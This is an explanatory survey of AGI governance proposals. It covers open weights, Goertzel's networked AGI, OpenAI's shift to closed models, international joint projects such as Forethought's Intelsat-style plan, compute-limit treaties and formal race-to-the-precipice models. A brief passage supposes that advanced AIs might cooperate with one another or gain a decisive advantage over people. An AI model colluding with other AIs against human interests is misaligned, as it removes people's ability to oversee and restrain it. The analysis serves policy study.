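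AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought so. Neither defined AGI, and both were responding to GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from one American company. Goertzel's record is therefore poor evidence that an open project will reach AGI first, whatever the merits of building it openly.

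### Openness without easy copying

Goertzel no longer thinks that publishing a model's weights is enough to make it safe. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he calls ordinary open weights "trivially forkable", meaning anyone can take a copy, remove its safeguards and run it alone. He considers both a swarm of such models and secret corporate projects unsafe.

He wants most of an AGI's intelligence to depend on a shared network. Many AI agents would exchange knowledge, build reputations and improve together, and people could inspect how they reasoned. A thief could copy the code but would not have access to the other agents, so the copy would fall further and further behind.

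Goertzel admits that this might not be enough. A copy one-tenth as capable as the network might still help someone design a biological weapon. A government might rebuild much of the network for itself, and the richest participants might take over the system that governs the network.

One of the usual benefits of open source is that contributors can leave with the code and start their own version if a project's leaders behave badly, which gives the leaders a reason to listen. The harder it is to make a useful copy, the weaker that threat becomes. Goertzel's plan for OmegaClaw also uses independent copies to try out different designs and share the best parts.

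### OpenAI's change of course

The richest organization to promise open development was OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have much more power than everyone else. Goertzel recommended OpenAI on his website but warned that it was not committed to openness for the long term.

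The founders' private messages support his warning. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that they did not have to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission.

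In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for several months because it feared misuse. That year it also set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power. It later sold access to GPT-3 without publishing the weights. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training methods, citing competition and safety. It released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 but kept its most capable models closed.

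OpenAI closed its models because they might be dangerous and because they cost so much that it needed investors and customers. Any other open project that gets close to AGI is likely to face the same pressures. A promise to stay open is more believable if the project does not need to earn back the cost of training, or if its founders have given up the legal power to close it.

### Culture, defense and independence

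Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, makes a case for openness that does not depend on AGI, a term he dislikes. In interviews in 2024 he predicted that people would get most of their information through AI assistants. If those assistants all came from a few companies on the American West Coast, they would reflect a narrow range of languages, cultures and political opinions. LeCun thinks democracies need many AI assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers, so he wants open models that people everywhere can adapt. He has also suggested that data centers around the world could each use local data to train one shared model, so that people in many countries would help make it.

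Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, instead prioritizes defensive technology. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, that help people protect themselves without depending on a central authority. He thinks strong defenses help to preserve freedom, because people may turn to a powerful ruler for protection when attack is easier than defense.

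Buterin supports decentralization, but he does not want everyone to build AGI as fast as possible. In January 2025 he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Under this approach, AI chips might work only if several international bodies approved them each week. He saw this as an option if making people legally responsible for harm from AI proved too weak.

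Some governments want AI that a foreign company cannot switch off. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model with open weights, data and training code. Switzerland can train a successor with its own people and computers. Singapore chose a cheaper approach with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, several of which adapt open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Further progress on the adapted models depends partly on whether foreign companies keep publishing their weights.

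### Which aims require open weights?

Competition between developers is enough for some of these aims, even if all their models are closed. Others require open weights, and some require more than open weights.

| Aim | Would several closed developers be enough? | Would open weights be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a small group from gaining all the power | Partly, but one government might control them all | Partly, but only rich users could run the largest models on a great scale |
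| Let outsiders find flaws | Only if the developers admit inspectors | Partly, but outsiders also need the code and data |
| Let AGIs restrain one another | Yes, if their designs differ and none gets far ahead | No, if everyone uses the same model |
| Serve many cultures | Only if companies choose to serve small groups | Mostly, if local groups can afford to adapt a model |
| Keep AI running after a foreign supplier withdraws | Only if another supplier is available | Yes for the present model, but not for its successor |
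| Help defenders more than attackers | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Open weights would do little to help a community of AGIs guard one another, because many copies of one model would probably share the same blind spots. Bostrom similarly argues that open code spreads the same flaws to everyone, though his *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* finds the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial.

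Open weights alone would not meet Hibbard's demand for outside criticism, because critics would also need the code and information about the data. A company could instead show everything to a group of independent inspectors and keep the model closed. That would expose many flaws, but the public would have to trust the inspectors, and Hibbard wanted anyone to be able to examine the system.

A developer can also consult the public about an AI's values without releasing the model's weights. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a set of principles, then trained an experimental model to follow them. A closed developer could do the same with people in every country. But it could ignore their answers, and they would have no model of their own to use instead.

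The argument for open weights is strongest for a country that fears losing access to foreign models. Competition between American companies would not help if the US government told all of them to stop serving that country. Suppliers in several countries would give it more choice, but only a copy of the weights would let it keep running a model without anyone's permission, provided it had enough chips.

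Very few of these aims require AGI to be developed across borders, since one company in one country could publish its model for everyone. Goertzel's network and LeCun's shared training would also give people elsewhere a say in how the model is made, but both depend on developers in many countries building a competitive model together.

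## The case for a joint international project

Goertzel's network would let people in many countries help build AGI without asking their governments. Other writers want governments to build it together. The main reason, given in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), is that the first project to succeed might end up ruling the world, even if nobody planned it, so it matters who belongs to that project.

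The argument assumes that developers can make an AGI do what they intend. They would give it a written set of principles, and the project's governing board would interpret those principles and decide when to change them. Through the AGI, the board would also control later systems that the AGI helped to build. After a large intelligence explosion, the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would decide whether to give power back, for example by publishing the weights.

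Of a private company, a single government and a joint project, the company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding the parts it needs for chips. They would find it harder to restrain a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain, so a joint project is the most likely of the three to become a world government. Forethought still prefers a joint project, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist.

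The essay proposes that a coalition of democracies run the project, rather than all countries. One reason is that the United States would never give up enough power for a global democracy. Another is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This reasoning treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable. Someone who thinks each person has an equal claim to a say would count the last step as by far the largest, because it adds billions of people.

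Forethought calls these conclusions weakly held. They matter much less if AI progress is gradual or competitors soon catch up.

### Four designs

Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", copies the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out the plan in detail and includes a draft treaty. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies.

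The fourth design is a pooled effort that the US does not lead. Its likely members are middle powers, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, which are rich and technically strong but much weaker than the US or China. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but they also use the name for projects that include the US.

| | Who owns it | Who votes | Who holds the weights | Who may build outside it |
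|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Governments, with some shares for companies and individuals | Countries, in proportion to their shares | The founding countries, each with an encrypted part | Anyone below a compute limit; above it, only with permission |
| Bostrom | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders, some with many more votes than others | The company | Other companies, unless the host government allows only one |
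| Belfield | The US, its allies and companies | Mainly the US; allies are consulted | The project, and perhaps licensed organizations in member countries | Others at first, but they might lose access to the newest chips |
| Middle powers, or a CERN for AI | Member governments | Not settled | Not settled | Everyone, unless a treaty forbids it |

### Counting the votes in Forethought's plan

Forethought proposes nine founding members. Five are the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but would not be a founder because including it might keep China out. Taiwan and China could both join later.

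The US would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be divided among all countries in good standing, half equally and half by population. To pay for larger and larger training runs, the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members, companies and individuals, though only countries would have votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include choosing the company that builds the AGI, setting limits on the AGI's principles, deploying a model and releasing its weights. If countries held and voted every share, the results would be as follows:

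| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Founders in favor | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| The US and every country that is not a founder | 85% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |

The US could therefore run the project from day to day without being overruled. Its allies could block a major decision but not pass one without US support. Any four founders could block such a decision, and New Zealand's vote would count as much as Germany's. Together, the nine founders would have two-thirds of the votes with only a third of a percentage point to spare.

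The allies' position is weaker than it looks in the table, because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The US would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. It would have the same share of the votes at the start, before the project had sold those shares. The six-founder rule would be the only remaining check on the US, and the draft treaty leaves that rule out.

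Voting rights would also mean little if the US could seize the project once the project had AGI. Forethought therefore wants half the data centers to be outside the US and the leaders of every founding country to be able to shut all of them down. Six founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the weights. Shamir's secret sharing could enforce this. It hides the decryption key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the curve and find the key, but five learn nothing about it. This protects stored weights better than a model in use, because the chips running a model need to read its weights.

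Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the plan, concedes that the US might not accept shared kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10^27 calculations, about 50 times as many as Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would get access to some of the AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that neither joined nor kept to the limit. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

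### Buying a share in AGI

Bostrom doubts that governments could set up anything like this in time, and prefers to build on institutions that already work. In his model, AGI companies stay private and sell shares worldwide, including to citizens and governments of rival countries. One country might own up to 20%. The host government, probably the US, could still regulate a company or halt its work, but would promise not to nationalize it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the present situation is fairly close to this model, so he is partly arguing against moving away from it.

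Bostrom expects property law to hold up better than a new organization, because many powerful people would own shares and want to protect them. Rivals would also have a peaceful way to profit from AGI. He accepts that China would probably continue its own projects, and claims only that it might pursue them with less urgency.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the world than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans owned an equal part of a national project, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's stocks is 0.90 to 0.92, which is a little more equal.

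This comparison is more informative about profits than about control. In Bostrom's example, one class of shares has one vote each and another has 1,000 votes each. Some of the 1,000-vote shares would go to "key parties" as founders' shares. If there were one 1,000-vote share for every 1,000 ordinary shares, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would get about 0.1% of the profits and half the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the model doesn't guarantee this. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the US government, which could forbid the company to sell its best AI abroad.

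### Allies with and without the United States

Belfield is more candid about who would be in charge. The US would make the decisions and run security at data centers on its own soil. Allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and energy, and the US would inform and consult them. The allies' main power would be the threat to leave. He compares this to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies get different levels of access depending on what they pay.

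The partnership would begin by training one frontier model, then build larger ones if that went well. Members might use the models through a programming interface, or the project could send the weights to licensed organizations in each country and monitor those weights much as inspectors monitor the uranium in power stations. Belfield would not ban private frontier models, but the project would buy the newest chips first, perhaps all of them, and companies would get them after the project had moved on to the next generation.

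Aschenbrenner's plan for a national project also includes allies, under something like the wartime Quebec Agreement. By Belfield's account, Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but the US excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Allies in an AGI project would therefore have a strong reason to secure written rights and some physical control before contributing anything.

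If the US refused to share, its allies might build AGI without it. They could combine the chip industries of the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia, though they have much less computing power than the US. In 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion over five to seven years on AI research, inspired by CERN. Forethought mentions Airbus as a more commercial precedent. France, Germany, Spain and Britain created it to compete with Boeing, and it now has most of the market.

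A joint project without the US would be weakest on defense. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the US for protection against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could provide it instead. He considers such a project a distant second best, useful mostly as a threat that might persuade the US to include its allies. It would also do little to prevent an unsafe AGI elsewhere, since American and Chinese developers could continue as before.

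### What earlier joint projects achieved

Intelsat is the most encouraging precedent. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US could have built a satellite network alone but chose to include other countries, largely to win over developing nations during the Cold War. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. Two years later, the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed a temporary agreement. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

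The US began with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%, and the American company that managed the network gradually gave up that role.

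This last part may not carry over to AGI. The US agreed to have less control a few years later because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. In the scenario that worries Forethought, the leader's advantage would grow enormously, and the leader would have little reason to honor a promise to renegotiate. Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to make such a bargain if it expects to become more dominant. Military use is also harder to separate from civilian use. Armed forces built their own satellite systems and left Intelsat to civilians, but an AGI good enough to run a business could also help plan a war.

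Intelsat eventually lost its near-monopoly. The Soviet Union started a small rival network in 1971, national and regional satellites and undersea cables followed, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An AGI project that needed a lasting monopoly would have to restrain competitors much more firmly than Intelsat did.

CERN shows that countries can share expensive machines for decades. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and each member has one vote in its council, whatever it pays. It grew one accelerator at a time, and Belfield would like a joint AGI project to grow in the same way. Its largest machine took 14 years from approval in 1994 to its first beams in 2008. A national project is not always faster or more dependable. In 1993 Congress canceled a larger American accelerator after spending about $2 billion. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so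 it has never had to keep a dangerous discovery secret.

The US and China are both members of ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, along with the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. The idea came out of a US-Soviet summit in 1985, and the members signed the final agreement in 2006. They hoped to start the reactor in about 2016, but a revised plan in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034. The estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Members mostly contribute parts rather than money because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them, and this has made the reactor harder to assemble.

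The ITER fusion project survived years of hostility between its members partly because nobody expects it to give them a military advantage, so it is poor evidence that the US and China could build AGI together. Belfield thinks a joint US-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. The F-35 program may be the closest match for his own plan. It has military value and many foreign partners, and it is notorious for delays and overspending.

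### Objections and replies

Bostrom doubts that an international organization could keep up with private companies. To address this, Forethought would have a company do the work and the US make routine decisions, so that most choices would not need a negotiation. The project would also use 3 to 10 times as much computing power on a training run as companies otherwise would. This would probably bring AGI sooner, but Forethought accepts that so the project can gain a lead long enough to stop and start development at will.

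More members also mean more people who might leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield replies that there were American spies too, and that the US already shares very sensitive intelligence with a few allies. To reduce the risk of leaks, he would keep the data centers in the US. Forethought would spread them over several countries to stop the US from taking over, but this would give spies more places to target.

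A joint project might also become a monopoly that nobody outside it could restrain. Hadshar and Davidson, also writing for Forethought, opposed a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. Defenders answer that the members of a joint project would watch one another. That helps the members more than everyone else, since all of them would profit from keeping outsiders dependent. Under Forethought's plan, a country of 10 million people that did not invest would get roughly 0.03% of the profits and no seat on the board, since only countries that provide more than 1% of the investment get one.

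Finally, the US may see no reason to join. It already has the leading companies, and even Forethought's mild limits would reduce its freedom somewhat. Forethought argues that joining could let the US share costs, get a more secure supply of chips, and attract foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate the world. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, or even sell them to China.

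Forethought admits that such threats are far from anything governments would do today, but thinks they would become realistic if leaders believed an intelligence explosion was close. It thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which would leave the allies with little leverage. William MacAskill, the philosopher behind the plan, has become less sure that it is desirable. He now thinks it is more likely that an intelligence explosion would be mild and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

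### Stopping first and resuming together

Some people want countries to restrict frontier AI first and lift the restrictions only when a joint project is ready. In 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed a limit on the computing power used to train AI. Before lifting it, countries would need reliable alignment methods, strong controls on misuse, and a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

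*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement could end. It assumes that China and all the NATO countries have signed but a few less capable countries have not. The limit would slow progress without stopping it, because developers could still find better data and methods.

Finke thinks a joint project would ease the race between companies, and that it would be easy to check whether the project existed. But creating it would not show that AI had become safe, and the project would still have to decide when to go further. Governments might never agree to create something that could become more powerful than any of them, so the restrictions could last much longer than intended. If the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could also keep the restrictions in place by staying out.

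He therefore recommends a five-year limit on the agreement, rather than making a joint project the main condition for ending it. During those years, a new organization would work out the conditions for safely resuming development, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, so the other countries would have some time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

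This plan gives a lot of power to whoever most wants to resume. A government could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and let the agreement expire. Finke found no good model in arms control or environmental law for avoiding this. None of the treaties he studied sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has succeeded. Most only have rules for how a country can leave, as the US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

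Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a much shorter pause, in which the US would stop frontier development for one month once AI passed certain thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems ahead. Intelsat's temporary agreement covered only satellites and still took two years to arrange, so a month would be enough only if governments had done most of the drafting beforehand.

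### What governments have agreed

By December 2026, no group of governments had agreed to build AGI together. In September, the US and China did set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese statement calls it the AI Dialogue. President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

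When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). Just before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those limits are an attempt to win a race, though incident reports and basic safety rules might make it less dangerous.

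China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding agreement on July 16. At its launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

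Its tasks are much more modest than building AGI. According to the law professor Magliveras (2026), it will help members find AI products and partners, train people, coordinate standards, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. It is limited to civilian uses. Members will decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. China would therefore have no built-in majority like the one Forethought's proposal gives the US, though it would have the advantages of being founder and host.

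Any country may join, but Magliveras expects little interest from the European Union, which has its own AI law. The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. In November, China became the first country to approve it, and by then there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

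## The case for few developers and guarded research

A joint international project would reduce the number of AGI developers by agreement between governments. People who take the fourth position also want few developers, but they care mainly about whether the leading developer, whoever it is, would have time to be careful. The usual starting point for this argument is *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which Bostrom released as a report in 2016 and published in a journal in 2017.

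He uses "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as is practical, which goes well beyond releasing a model's weights. He asks how this would affect the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who control a very powerful AI to use it for the common good.

### How openness could tighten the race

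Openness may bring AGI sooner, because researchers can build on one another's work and repeat less of it. It could also slow progress, since a company that has to share its ideas may earn less from them and spend less on research. Some incentives would remain, because the best young researchers prefer employers that let them publish, and a company that thinks of something first has a head start even if everyone is free to copy it. Bostrom guesses that a developer choosing to be somewhat more open would speed up progress a little.

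Whether faster AI development is good depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of people die each year, so a superintelligence that could greatly lower the death rate would save more of the people now alive if it came sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about having time to make AI safe. Bostrom treats speed as a minor matter either way, because he expects openness to change it only modestly.

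He worries more about how close the race would be. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks that only a developer with a long lead can pause for safety work and still be first. Such a pause would be vital if some of that work could begin only once the AI was otherwise finished. A developer would also need a long lead if safety made its AI less capable. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead could use it without being overtaken while looking for something better. And a large group of near-equal competitors probably includes at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards.

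Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have the long lead, but Bostrom's argument would apply to any leader, including one most people would not want in charge.

Openness would also reduce the chance of a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, whether democratic or not. He sees several dangers in a world without one. Some future technology might make attack much easier than defense. If an organism that could devastate nature became cheap to engineer but remained very expensive to protect against, one of many independent powers would probably release it eventually, by accident or on purpose. Competing owners might also keep adding digital workers until each earned only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. If those workers could suffer, a country that passed laws to protect them might lose the work to other countries.

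### What openness might improve

Bostrom also sees a benefit in a close race, which makes it less likely that one small group captures the future. This matters a great deal to anyone who expects to be outside that group, since a person gains much more from getting a small share of an enormously rich future instead of nothing than from getting a large share instead of a small one. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today therefore has a reason to prefer a close race, even if it is more dangerous for later generations.

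Outsiders might also help more with safety than with capability. A team finds out quickly if its AI does not work, but it can deceive itself for a long time about whether the AI is safe. Outside critics are less likely to share the team's blind spots. They may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving someone else's product.

His judgment depends on what a developer shares:

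| What the developer shares | Likely effects | Bostrom's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scientific ideas | Faster spread of useful technology, but a closer race | Good at first, probably harmful near AGI |
| Safety methods and knowledge of risks | Better precautions everywhere | Good, if it gives away little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Mixed |
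| Goals and governance | More trust, and more support for projects with widely shared aims | Good |

A developer could therefore publish its research now and stop when AGI is close, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders planned in private. But a promise to share does not reassure anyone who fears a monopoly if the developer can withdraw it then. Bostrom recognizes this difficulty and calls his conclusions tentative, though he thinks a closer race is, on balance, bad for humanity's long-term survival.

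What a company discloses also affects which government, if any, ends up in control. If a company reveals how capable its AI is, its government can see when to take over. If the company publishes its code, the work spreads to other organizations and countries, leaving less for any one government to seize.

### Would many AIs check one another?

Goertzel and Pitt hoped that AGIs of roughly equal power would correct any one that behaved badly. Bostrom doubts this because systems built from the same open code may share the same flaw, and because several AIs could balance one another's power and still treat people badly. Competition among humans, for example, did not protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

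The balance might not last either. One AI, or an alliance of them, could make a discovery that gave it a decisive advantage. Advanced AIs might cooperate more effectively than people can. Automated systems can also fail together in ways nobody designed, as stock-trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010.

If a balance of AIs did help, a single developer might be best placed to create one, because it could make the AIs equally strong. But its AIs might share more flaws than AIs from different companies, and the developer would have little reason to give any of them goals that conflicted with its own.

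Bostrom describes one hopeful scenario, in which AIs with different goals compete to serve people as companies compete for customers. He thinks this would probably require a state strong enough to enforce the law on all of them. Without one, people might be in the position of the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, whose safety depended on choosing the winning side among much stronger powers.

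### When one idea is missing

Openness can even help a small group to take control. Bostrom shows how with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that AGI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A researcher who works alone for *y* years has the following chance of finding a particular idea:

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For a team of *n* researchers who share everything, the chance is

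q = 1 − e^(−rny)

Both need all *k* ideas, so their chances of building AGI are p^k and q^k. The team's advantage is (q/p)^k. With ry = 0.1 and a team of ten, the results are:

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5% | 63% | About 6.6 times |
| Five | About 1 in 128,000 | 10% | About 13,000 times |

If all research is secret, each group has to find all five ideas by itself, and large projects have an enormous advantage. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, a team ten times as large is less than seven times as likely to find it. Ten people working separately would together have the same chance as the team.

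This would matter most if the world already had more than enough computing power for AGI, so that one last idea could set off an intelligence explosion. A few people might then be the first to have that idea. If computing power were scarce, sharing ideas would instead favor the governments and rich companies that own the chips. The high cost of training a leading model today suggests that chips matter more. AIs that do research would strengthen this effect, since the number of researchers in a project would depend on how many copies of the AI it could run.

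### How teams choose between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about close races mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, skill affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

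A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* now stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams do not know how capable anyone is, including themselves. They all choose the same level of safety and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, in which case the team gets 1 if it won and 1 − *e* if it lost, so winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The expected gain is therefore ε × *se*/μ.

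The cost is that the team might have won anyway. This has a probability of 1/n, and the team's AI would now be more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

This holds when μ is less than *en*. If μ is larger, cutting corners is never worthwhile, so every team chooses full safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

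With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 0.5 for two teams and 0.8 for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 0 for two teams and 0.6 for five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it expects to suffer less often from its own recklessness, but it gains just as much as before by taking fewer precautions.

### What changes when teams know more

In 2013 it was reasonable to model teams as knowing nothing about their own prospects. They knew their staff and computers, but not how hard AGI would be or which approach would work. Today's companies know much more, so two other versions of the model are probably closer to the present.

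In one of them, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's. It chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so only teams that know they are weak take risks. In the other, everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is the gap in capability between the best two teams, so it takes almost no precautions if the two are almost equal. The second team could overtake the leader only by being so reckless that the added danger canceled the benefit of winning.

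Armstrong and colleagues give general formulas for the risk of disaster in each case. The table applies them to two teams and to five.

| Enmity and importance of skill | No one knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 5 | 0% → 0% | 5.3% → 16.7% | 19% → 39% |
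| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 1.3% | 9.7% → 22% |

The researchers were surprised to find that the race is never safer when developers have some knowledge than when they have none. But it can be safer when developers know about their rivals than when they know only about themselves, as the second row shows.

The last row is an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Each of the five teams is more willing to take risks, but the winner is less likely to be weak enough to take them. With two teams, the winner takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, which happens 9% of the time, and a third of those cases end in disaster. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, but the winner falls below it only 7.8% of the time, and only a sixth of those cases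 end in disaster.

### Rival nations and friendly teams

The exception disappears when the teams are hostile. At μ = 5, five teams are safer than two only if enmity (e) is below about 0.68. At e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 5.3% to 16.7%. Splitting up a project might therefore help among scientists who would be fairly happy to see one another succeed, but not among nations that fear being conquered. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even among the scientists, the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about one another's abilities.

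Reducing enmity can lower the risk as much as reducing the number of teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, *en*. With μ = 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.2 take no risks, whereas two completely hostile teams have a 50% chance of disaster. This is why the researchers recommend building trust and sharing technology as well as merging projects. Bostrom adds that developers could own shares in one another, so that each would profit if a rival won.

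A merger that frightens other countries might not reduce the risk. If three American companies and one Chinese company each had an enmity of 0.5, again with μ = 1, the risk would be 50%. Merging the American companies would leave two teams and cut the risk to zero. But if the merger convinced each side that the other's victory would be a disaster, enmity would rise to 1 and the risk would return to 50%. Hadshar and Davidson similarly warned that a single Western project might lead China to speed up.

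### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that the case for ignorance about rivals is weaker than the 2013 model suggests. The 2013 model assumes the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. In the 2023 model, two states compete and luck also affects who wins. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where *lead* is its score minus its rival's and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state would win 65% of the time if *m* were 6 and 99% of the time if *m* were 50.

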